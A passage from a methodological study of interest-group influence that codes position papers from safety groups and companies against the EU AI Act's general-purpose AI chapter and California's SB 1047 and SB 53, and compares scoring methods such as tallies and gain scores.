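> Developers must not release a frontier model until an independent auditor approves it.

The law says this:

> A developer may release a frontier model before an independent auditor approves it, if the developer publishes a safety plan.

A human coder would mark the demand as unmet. On the scale of values in the previous section, the group is at 75 and the clause is at 25.

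Software that counts words would first delete the common ones. Typical lists of these include "not", "until" and "before", and some also include "must" and "may". The deleted words are the ones that make the demand and the clause disagree. All seven stems left in the demand then appear in the clause, and the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts is 0.84. Wordfish needs whole documents and could not place single sentences, but it would use the same reduced counts.

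Word counts can also miss agreement. If the group had written "No outside sign-off, no launch" and the law had forbidden deployment without an accredited assessor's certificate, the two positions would match but share no important words.

An embedding model would handle that second pair better, because it can match "sign-off" with "certificate". It could well fail on the first pair, because both sentences are about auditors approving frontier models before release, so both would lie close to a description of third-party audits. A theme count like Lake's would have the same problem if both sentences counted as auditing under its rules.

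A capable language model would probably detect that "may release" contradicts "must not release", but subtler mistakes are more likely. It might code the demand as partly met because the clause mentions an auditor and requires a safety plan, even though the group asked for approval and the clause doesn't require it. If another article defines "independent auditor" to include the developer's own staff, a model given only the clause will miss this. If the prompt names a well-known organisation, the model may code what it has learned about that organisation rather than what the document says.

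Researchers can guard against some of this by hiding the group's name, supplying the definitions and exemptions with the clause, and requiring the model to quote the words that support its answer. Running each pair several times, and on more than one model, shows which answers are unstable. But different models can make the same mistake, so researchers still need to compare the models' answers with people's, even when the models agree.

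### Measuring the error that matters

A language model can code most demands correctly and still produce a large error in a group's score. Suppose a group made 20 demands and the law meets six, so its true score is 30 per cent. The model recognises all six but also counts two unmet demands as met because the law mentions their subject. It has coded 18 of the 20 demands correctly, which is 90 per cent accuracy, but it gives the group a score of 40 per cent. If the model had instead missed one met demand and counted one unmet demand as met, its accuracy would still be 90 per cent and the score would be correct.

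Dür hopes that coding errors will cancel out over many cases, but that requires errors in both directions. Software that mistakes a shared topic for agreement errs mostly in one direction. It overstates the success of anyone who wrote about the subjects the law covers, whether a safety group that asked for strict audits or a trade body that wrote ten pages against them.

A validation study should report false successes and missed successes separately, with separate figures for safety groups and companies. People should code the test pairs before seeing the software's answers, and the researchers should not use those pairs to improve the prompt. They should also record the exact model version, because a provider may replace it before anyone tries to repeat the study.

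Four laws and a few safety groups may produce only a few hundred pairs of demands and clauses, and two people can code them all. Software is then most useful for finding passages the coders overlooked in long submissions and statutes, because a person reads each passage before it changes a score.

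## Scoring the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI according to its use. A system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face none. The draft did not deal well with models that could do both jobs and thousands of others. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts how that changed. The Future of Life Institute, where he is head of European policy and research, pointed out the gap in August 2021, as did other organisations. That November Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. France developed the proposal in 2022, and by the end of that year the Council had agreed that providers of such systems should have some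 duties.

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed its own duties for "foundation models", such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in closed talks known as a trilogue. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as among the most controversial subjects of those talks. The three institutions reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

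The resulting chapter has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53*. The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the extra duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. (The Future of Life Institute runs that website, so anyone scoring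 the institute should check the wording against the official text.)

### The Future of Life Institute's five demands

Brakel and Uuk's July 2023 position paper for the institute opens with five recommendations to the negotiators. Another coder could reasonably dispute some of the codes below, so the table gives the main doubt about each.

| Demand | Clause in the Act | Code | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
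| One broad class of general-purpose systems, with the same duties | Articles 3(63), 51 and 53 | Partly | One definition, but two tiers of duties |
| "Know-your-customer" checks | None in Articles 53 or 55 | Not | Providers may choose such checks to reduce risk |
| Third-party conformity assessment | Article 55(1)(a), Recital 114 | Not | Providers must test their models, and may use outsiders |
| No escape by ruling out high-risk uses | Articles 53 and 55 | Attained | Article 25(2) keeps a narrower exemption |
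| A new EU agency as AI Office | Article 3(47) | Partly | The office exists, but inside the Commission |

The institute's first demand was that foundation models and generative AI count as general-purpose systems, under one definition and one set of duties. The Parliament's draft had defined foundation models separately. Gstrein and colleagues point out that the final Act drops that distinction and uses only the general-purpose category. The institute therefore got the single definition, but it did not get the single set of duties.

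The customer checks are simpler to score. Brakel and Uuk drafted a clause that would have made providers ask business customers what they planned to do with a system, check regularly that they were doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if a check revealed a risk. The Act contains no such duty, so the demand was not met, even though a provider might decide that checking customers is the best way to mitigate systemic risks.

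The institute wanted conformity assessment to involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Accredited auditors would have to sign off on a system before its release. The paper rejected "internal control", in which the provider assesses itself. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its own model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that this testing can be internal or independent. No outsider has to approve the release. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, but does not have to do so before a model goes on sale. A generous coder might still give half a point for mandatory testing, which would raise the institute's score by 10 percentage points.

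The fourth demand concerned Article 4c of the Council's draft, which exempted a provider that had ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk argued that large companies would use this exemption to push all the compliance work onto smaller customers. The chapter has no such exemption, but Article 25(2), which is outside the chapter, keeps a similar one for AI systems. If another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply information and technical access. As adopted in 2024, the Act lifts that duty if the provider had clearly specified that nobody should make the system high-risk.

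The AI Office is the hardest to code. According to Uuk, it employs more than 125 people, has a unit for AI safety and is the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. But the institute asked for an independent body, and Article 3(47) defines the office as a function of the Commission. Someone who cares mainly about what the office does would code the demand as attained, while someone worried about political pressure on the Commission might code it as not attained.

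With one demand attained and two partly attained, the score is

(1 + ½ × 2) ÷ 5 = 40 per cent

The score would be 20 per cent if partial matches earned no credit and 60 per cent if they earned full credit. It also depends on which demands are counted. Elsewhere in the paper, Brakel and Uuk asked legislators to put the rules in the Act itself instead of leaving them to later implementing acts, and the legislators did so. They also wanted the rules on high-risk systems to cover risks to "society as a whole". The final Act uses that phrase only in its definition of systemic risk from models, so this demand merits half a point at most. With that half point, adding both demands would raise the score to 3.5 out of 7, or 50 per cent. The five opening recommendations are the better list because the institute chose them itself.

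### A second safety group

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG) is a science-policy organisation that works to reduce risks from advanced AI. In October 2023, it sent the negotiators six recommendations. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) sets them out with proposed legal wording.

| Demand | Clause in the Act | Code | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate frontier tier, initially set by computing power | Article 51 | Attained | RCG suggested a lower threshold |
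| Evaluations and tests led by independent auditors | Article 55(1)(a), Recital 114 | Partly | Testing is mandatory, but can be in-house |
| A risk management system | Article 55(1)(b) | Attained | No stated level of acceptable risk |
| Control over access, logs of use and contingency plans | Article 55(1)(c) | Partly | Providers report incidents and corrective measures only |
| An independent AI Office with legal personality | Article 3(47) | Partly | The office is part of the Commission |
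| No open-source exemption for frontier models | Article 53(2) | Attained | RCG also wanted developers to be partly liable for harm |

RCG scores (3 + ½ × 3) ÷ 6, or 75 per cent, nearly twice the institute's score.

The same clause on testing earns RCG half a point and the institute nothing. This is defensible because RCG asked for both mandatory evaluations and independent evaluators, and got the first. The Council's draft already included some form of assessment, so the institute asked only that an outsider carry it out. If a stricter coder also gave RCG nothing for this clause, RCG's score would fall to 67 per cent.

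Some of RCG's demands were also easier to win. Bas notes that both the Council's and the Parliament's drafts already covered open-source models. RCG asked negotiators to keep that rule for the most capable models and was content to exempt the rest. The final Act does almost exactly this, exempting open-source providers from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. A larger share of the institute's demands were for things that neither draft contained.

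Both groups wanted outside assessment and an independent AI Office. They also agreed on know-your-customer checks, which Bas recommends, citing the institute's paper. Neither group fully got any of these measures.

### The disagreement over tiers

The two groups clearly disagreed on whether the most capable models should have a stricter tier of their own.

Brakel and Uuk preferred the Council's approach, which did not distinguish between classes of general-purpose AI, because they feared that companies would exploit a distinction. In July 2023 Anthropic sold Claude only as a finished product, so by their reading it would not have counted as a foundation model under the Parliament's draft. Other companies might then have withheld their models from European businesses for a while to escape the heavier duties.

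Bas argued that a separate tier would relieve smaller developers and, because it would cover only a handful of companies, let legislators justify much stricter duties. The paper suggested starting at 10²⁴ operations, which only seven models then exceeded. It also acknowledged that the idea has weaknesses, because computing gets cheaper and some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, can be dangerous with much less of it. RCG therefore wanted other benchmarks alongside the threshold, and Article 51 allows them.

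The Act's threshold is ten times higher than RCG's suggestion, so the upper tier covers fewer models than RCG had in mind. Still, RCG won on the principle of tiers and the institute lost. Because the two groups wanted different things on tiers, a combined score for "AI safety" hides this result, whether it averages the groups' scores (58 per cent) or pools their 11 demands (59 per cent). Without the tier demands, the institute's score rises to 50 per cent, RCG's falls to 70, and the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 20.

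Companies also disagreed about tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, quotes position papers that Microsoft and Google sent to member states' governments during the trilogue.

| | A stricter tier for the most capable models | Duties for other general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes, the same ones |
| RCG | Yes | Yes, lighter ones |
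| Microsoft, October 2023 | Yes | No |
| Google, October 2023 | No | No |
| Final Act | Yes | Yes, lighter ones |

The second column is needed because scoring actors only on whether they wanted a stricter tier would group the Future of Life Institute with Google, and RCG with Microsoft. The institute opposed tiers because it wanted strict duties for everyone. Google had argued in September for regulating only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. It compared the proposed tier to checking how a company builds a car instead of crash-testing it.

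The gain score also fails on this issue. Put "no stricter tier" at 0 and "a stricter tier" at 100. With no law there is no tier, so the reversion point is 0. The institute's gain is then

|0 − 0| − |0 − 100| = −100

This implies that the institute would have preferred no rules to rules with two tiers, which is hard to believe of a group that wanted a strong AI Act. It cared about tiers only if there were duties to divide between them. The tally avoids this problem.

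It is unclear how much the institute minded losing. It objected to a distinction that depended on how a company sold its model. Training takes the same amount of computing however the company sells the result, so the Act's threshold does not create that loophole. Uuk's biography beside his 2026 article credits him with helping to shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and the article describes the tiered design as a successful adaptation. He may have changed his mind during the negotiations, or the paper may have overstated the institute's opposition. The institute probably doesn't regard a clause it takes credit for as a defeat, but the code follows its stated position of July 2023.

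### Three starting points

Coding the earlier texts the same way shows how the institute fared during the negotiations. In the table, 1 means attained and ½ means partly attained.

| Demand | No law | 2021 proposal | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad class | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Customer checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third-party assessment | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| No escape through declared uses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
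| New EU agency | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2½ | 2 |

The Parliament gets half a point for third-party assessment because its draft referred to independent experts but not to approval by a notified body. It gets a full point for the agency because it proposed the independent AI Office the institute supported.

The institute gained 40 points out of 100 if the starting point is no law or the 2021 proposal, but lost 10 if it is the Parliament's text. The first two starting points give the same result here only because the 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. They would give different results for a digital-rights group, since the proposal already contained many duties for high-risk systems.

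RCG's score rises from every starting point. The Parliament's draft scores zero on two of RCG's six demands, because it had no compute-based tier and because Bas complained that no version gave enough weight to what providers must do after release. It earns full marks on the other four if the coder is generous about the role of independent experts. Its total is then 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the final Act. Between June and December 2023, therefore, one safety group lost ground and RCG gained a little.

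The best starting point for the main score is the absence of a law, because the Parliament could not have enacted its text without the Council. Having no law was also a realistic outcome. In November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, the Parliament's negotiators walked out, and the Act was at risk of not passing before the European elections.

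### Rival accounts of who shaped the chapter

Much of the disagreement about who shaped the chapter also comes from where each account starts. Uuk starts in 2021, with a draft that did not address general-purpose models, and ends with a binding chapter about them. By his account, the institute and others had spotted the problem well before ChatGPT made it impossible for politicians to ignore.

Corporate Europe Observatory begins its account of the Parliament's retreat in March 2023, when the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members registered 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month in the period studied. In the following months the Parliament dropped the high-risk label and settled on lighter duties for foundation models. By 12 October, members had registered 277 such meetings for the year, 185 of them with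 companies or trade associations. The organisation concludes that big technology companies largely succeeded in preventing necessary requirements.

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, Wang (2025) argues that small European companies got the rules weakened. The thesis traces the decisions through official documents, company papers and press reports. In Wang's account, lawmakers resisted the large American companies until June 2023. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha then entered the debate with the support of their national governments, and by December the lawmakers had given up many of the strict rules. Wang attributes the small companies' success to better access, more credible technical information, and an appeal to technological sovereignty that suited European politicians.

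The two accounts of corporate influence describe the spring of 2023 differently because they start from different texts. Corporate Europe Observatory says Parliament softened its plans, and Wang says the text became stricter. Both are right, since the June text was milder than the March proposal but stricter than the Council's text of December 2022.

Corporate Europe Observatory could reply to Wang that the small companies were hardly separate from the large ones. Mistral's founders had worked at Meta and Google, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of its main investors. Aleph Alpha had partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. Wang could answer that the large companies had been making much the same case for months, that the decisive change came only when France, Germany and Italy took it up, and that governments that ignored Google might well listen to a domestic start-up.

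Uuk could reply to both that explaining why the chapter became weaker doesn't explain why it exists. Three of the largest member states reportedly wanted no binding rules for these models, but the final Act includes them. Article 53 binds every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from its exemptions for open-source releases, so Wang overstates the chapter's weakness in describing it as limited duties for a very few models and mere encouragement of self-regulation for the rest.

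The critics also have a good reply to Uuk. Wang's thesis treats the tiers as a concession in which governments relieved most developers of heavier duties. On that reading, the stricter tier is what remained, and it is not evidence that safety groups prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that talk of existential risk helped large companies by giving them access to politicians and drawing attention away from the harm that AI was already doing.

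Scoring a company provides a partial check. In the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, exempt models that were not on the market, drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material, and apply duties only to the most capable models. The final articles on providers' duties do not require independent experts, and the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. But the Act does require a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Microsoft got about half of the last demand, since ordinary models have lighter duties instead of none. Its score is 2.5 out of 4, or 63 per cent, between those of the two safety groups. (A critic of Microsoft chose which demands to quote, so the company's own list might give a different result.)

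This result fits the claim that large companies weakened the checks on providers, but not the claim that they largely escaped regulation. RCG and Microsoft both demanded the stricter tier, but they wrote in October 2023, when negotiators were already discussing one. Corporate Europe Observatory believes Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, because Microsoft's paper endorsing the idea is dated four days before the first public reports. At least one of those positions may therefore have followed the negotiations instead of shaping them.

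### When is the text final?

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The code appeared on 10 July 2025. According to Uuk, more than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter asks signatories, with some exceptions, to have independent external evaluators test their models. If the Code counted, the institute's demand for third-party assessment would move from "not" to "partly", and its overall score would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. But a release does not need the evaluators' approval, and a company can decline to sign and show compliance by other means. The Code is therefore best reported separately from the binding text.

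Groups also lobbied over the Code itself. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports on an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another group that monitors lobbying. They found that the drafters invited model providers to dedicated workshops, while other participants could mostly just use emojis to vote on questions and comments. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part. A full study would score the Code as a second outcome, using demands that groups made while experts were drafting it, because the 2023 position papers concerned a different negotiation.

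The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus left Articles 51 and 53 unchanged, including the 10²⁵ threshold, but affected the Code and the AI Office.

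The original Article 56(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) removes this power because, according to its preamble, the codes have limited legal effect. Providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. For the institute, the change rules out one way the Code's provisions on outside evaluation might have gained more legal weight.

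The AI Office now supervises many AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. It also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, a regulator that can inspect products and withdraw them from sale. These changes serve the institute's aim of strong central enforcement, but the office is still part of the Commission, so the code remains "partly".

A new provision in the Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for assessing certain AI systems before they go on the market. It applies only to systems under the AI Office's supervision that already needed a third-party assessment, and it does not create a general duty to have models assessed. A coder could easily mistake it for a provision that meets the institute's third demand.

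None of these amendments changes a code for either group, so their scores in late 2026 are still 40 and 75 per cent. The scores could change without another vote on the Act, because Article 51 lets the Commission amend the computing threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that supplements or adjusts a law. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, RCG would still have its separate tier, but the threshold would be a hundred times higher than the one it suggested. A coder might then change the code from "attained" to "partly", which would lower RCG's score to 67 per cent.

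The Act as adopted in June 2024 is the sensible outcome for the main score, because the groups were trying to change that text in 2023. The Code and the amended Act can each have a dated column. A column for compliance would have to wait longer because, as Uuk notes, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the rules.

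## Scoring California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The California bills are in some ways easier to score than the AI Act, because the legislature publishes every version of a bill and its committees list who supported and opposed it. But the governor vetoed SB 1047, and several of the groups to be scored helped write the bills.

### Who took sides on SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener developed SB 1047 from his earlier outline, SB 294. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, describes SB 294 as requiring AI labs to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they would respond to any risks they found. SB 294 also proposed strong liability for foreseeable harm. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed an amended version 32 to 1.

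The best record of the two sides is *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It lists 39 supporters, including the three co-sponsors, and 19 opponents. Two more organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, would support the bill if the legislature amended it. Another two, BSA and California Life Sciences, opposed it unless amended. A study that codes only "for" and "against" would have to assign those four to one side or the other.

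The lists can mislead in other ways. The opponents include the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which have no obvious stake in frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, so many of the 19 opponents may have signed the same letter, and counting them as 19 independent positions would exaggerate the opposition. The supporters include safety groups such as Redwood Research, but also start-ups and the state council of a large trade union. The analysis gives one co-sponsor two names, Economic Security California Action in the summary and Economic Security Project Action in the list, so software that matches names would count four co-sponsors instead of three.

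Neither June list contains OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the companies that SB 1047 was mainly about. Scorers have to take their positions from the letters the companies sent later that summer.

### Seven issues from introduction to passage

The table compares SB 1047 as introduced (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) with the text that both chambers passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

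| Issue | Introduced, February 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Filed with the state | Published, with redactions |
| Fines on developers before harm | Up to 10 per cent of development cost for a first violation | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| New agency | A Frontier Model Division that sets standards | A nine-member board that approves another agency's regulations |
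| Shutdown capability | Extends to copies and derivative models | Only what the developer controls |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Also contractors, and dangers that break no law |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Most of the late changes came in August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August, followed by the enrolled text, the official copy for the governor, on 3 September. Anthropic described the bill in a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, between the two amendments. Its description matches the enrolled text on the issues in the table that the letter discusses, so the version it described and the enrolled version get the same codes on those issues.

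On this list, the August bill was weaker on three issues, stronger on three and unchanged on one, though both critics and supporters tended to describe it as weakened. It dropped the new state division and most of the state's power to fine developers before anything went wrong, but it added compulsory audits, published plans and much broader protection for whistleblowers.

Comparing only the first and last texts also misses changes made in between. The June committee amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. The passed bill brought audits forward by two years but dropped the certificate. A developer had to hire an auditor and publish a redacted report, and could then release the model whatever the auditor recommended. On the five-value scale used earlier, the June text belongs at 75 and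 the passed text at 50. For a safety group that wanted approval before release, the passed bill was therefore worse than the June text, even though its audit rules were stronger than those in the first version.

Amendments narrowed the power to fine developers but widened the power to seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop something). The introduced bill let courts fine a developer without any harm, but allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The passed bill required harm or an imminent threat before developers could be fined for breaking the main safety duties, but let the Attorney General seek an injunction for any violation. The legislature therefore kept enforcement before harm in a different form, which deserves half a point. A coder who reads only the clause on fines will conclude that the legislature abandoned it.

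Tracking complaints is a poor substitute for tracking positions, because a change to a bill can remove the grounds for a group's complaint without giving the group what it wanted. Before June, the bill let developers exempt a model from most duties if they could show in advance that it lacked dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no developer could show this before training the model, so the exemption was unusable. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and abolished it, so every model above the threshold faced the full duties.

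### What Anthropic asked for

Most opponents attacked the bill as a whole. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's position. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" of the bill. Letters like these are useful for scoring positions on whether California should pass the bill, but much less useful for scoring positions on audits or whistleblowers.

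Anthropic's letters are far more useful because they contain a list. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would do so if the legislature made all of its proposed changes. It wanted the state to punish companies for failing to prevent actual catastrophes and to leave the content of safety plans to the developers. Six of its requests were major ones:

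| Request, July 2024 | Passed bill | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Fines limited, injunctions not | Partly |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count in judging "reasonable care" | Section 22606(b) | Attained |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a board and regulations remain | Partly |
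| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped | Attained |
| Drop customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | Section 22604 keeps them | Not |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Section 22607 is broad | Not |

The score is (2 + ½ × 2) ÷ 6, or 50 per cent.

The letter also asked for nine minor changes. The passed bill met three of them: it required developers to publish a redacted plan, contained no threat of perjury, and let developers evaluate a model before the release duties applied. It partly met three more, which concerned how reproducible a company's tests had to be, when a modified model counts as a new one, and the deletion of dangerous models, which the bill no longer named as a remedy. It left out a longer deadline for incident reports (15 days instead of 72 hours), the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules, and a tighter definition of critical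 harm. The score for the minor changes is again 50 per cent, as is the score for all 15 requests.

Anthropic's own verdict is a rare outside check on such a score, because the company reached it without a tally. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill appeared to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which roughly matches the score. The precise agreement is partly an accident, since changing one of the six major codes by half a point would move the score by 8 percentage points.

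In its second letter, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. It still objected to the scope for injunctions and the unclear relationship between the agency and the auditors. A coder should record this as a favourable assessment with reservations rather than as support, which would hide the uncertainty and the objections.

### Scoring the veto

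The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9 and describes the bill as "light touch". Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected to standards based solely on a model's size and computing resources, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

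The whole bill can be scored on one rough line, with no law at 0 and the bill before the August amendments at 100. If Anthropic's July proposal is at 50 and "halfway" is taken literally, the passed bill is at 75. The spacing is invented, but it fits both of Anthropic's letters. Anthropic declined to support the July bill, which would have given it a gain of 50 − 50 = 0, and leaned in favour of the passed bill, which would have given it a gain of 50 − 25 = 25.

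The co-sponsors stand at 100. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which asked Newsom for a veto, stands at 0.

| Actor | Position | Gain if Newsom had signed | Distance after the veto | Gain after the veto | Gain measured from the passed bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 | −75 |
| Anthropic | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0 | −25 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 0 | −75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

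The veto left the law at the reversion point, so every gain is zero. The zeros accurately describe policy on the seven issues, because the veto kept all of SB 1047's duties out of California law. But they are useless for describing the contest, because they show a three-way draw when the Chamber got everything it asked for and the co-sponsors lost a bill that both houses had passed.

Distance does not fix this, because it measures how closely the law on a given day matches what an actor wants. After the veto, the Chamber gets a perfect score of 0 and the co-sponsors get the worst possible score, because the Chamber preferred to have no law. But the Chamber would also have scored 0 in January 2024, before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and so would any business that was content without a law and had never heard of the bill.

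The last column describes the contest best, and the case for using it is stronger here than in most defensive disputes, because a California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it. The passed bill was therefore the default when Newsom made his decision. For the whole process, from introduction to veto, the reversion point is still no law. A study should therefore report the zero as the main gain score and the last column beside it, labelled as the result of the final stage.

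The tally works even less well when a bill is vetoed. Three of Anthropic's six major requests were to remove the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rules and the customer checks. With no law, California has none of these, so Anthropic scores at least 50 per cent after the veto. That is no lower than its score on the bill itself, which it thought was probably worth having. Requests to delete a provision should count only if the bill becomes law.

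*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto of SB 1047 a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of the large companies. The scoring date determines how lasting the loss looks. A study that closed in October 2024 would record a complete defeat for the bill's co-sponsors, while one that closed a year later would include SB 53.

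### What came back in SB 53

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which had also been in SB 1047. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report in June, and Wiener then added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Wiener's office presented the bill as codifying voluntary commitments that the companies had already made.

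*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarises the signed law as requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how developers test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take when a model crosses a threshold. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

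The next table uses the same seven issues to show which of SB 1047's duties returned. A text scores 1 if it contains the duty in the stronger of the two forms SB 1047 gave it, and ½ if it contains a weaker form.

| Duty | SB 1047 introduced | SB 1047 passed | SB 53, early 2025 | SB 53 signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fines before harm | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| New agency | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
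| Shutdown capability | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Outside audits | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Incident reports in 72 hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Total out of 7 | 5½ | 5½ | 1 | 3 |

The published plan survived almost intact. Incident reports returned with the ordinary deadline that Anthropic had requested in 2024, 15 days, plus the new 24-hour rule for emergencies. The whistleblower protections also returned, but mainly for employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks, where SB 1047 had covered contractors and unpaid advisers too. The shutdown capability, the new board and the compulsory audits are gone. SB 53 asks large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, without requiring them to hire any. (Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement.)

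The code for fines is the most doubtful. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, such as failing to publish a framework, even if nobody was harmed. This restores a power that the August amendments had removed from SB 1047. But SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and the bill covered a newly trained model only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum was above $10 million. A coder who cares about deterrence would give SB 53 half a point, which would lower its total to 2½.

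With 3 points out of 7, SB 53 scores 43 per cent on this list. The three starting points give very different results:

- Compared with no law, the groups that wanted these duties gained 43 percentage points.
- Compared with SB 1047 as passed, which scores 79 per cent, they lost 36.
- Compared with SB 53 in early 2025, which scores 14 per cent, they gained 29.

The first figure belongs in the main score because California had no such law on the day of the vote. The second measures how much of the vetoed bill the groups failed to recover, not a loss of legal protection, since SB 1047 never took effect. The third is easy to misread because a bill that starts almost empty makes its supporters look successful however it ends, and because the result depends on which early version the researcher picks. For example, the July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature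 removed that requirement before the final vote, so measuring from July scores audits as a loss instead of no change.

A list built from SB 1047 also leaves out anything new in SB 53. That law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Neither duty has a row in the table, so the groups that asked for them get no points for doing so.

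New demands also appeared between the two bills. In March 2025, for example, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at FAR.AI, a research organisation on the June 2024 list of supporters, argued that developers should disclose a model's test results both with and without its safeguards. The paper noted that SB 1047 had not explicitly required this, but suggested that the proposed board might have added it through guidance. The demand came too late to be scored fairly against SB 1047, but it can be scored against SB 53, which does not explicitly require the comparison either. Possible future guidance should earn no credit under either bill.

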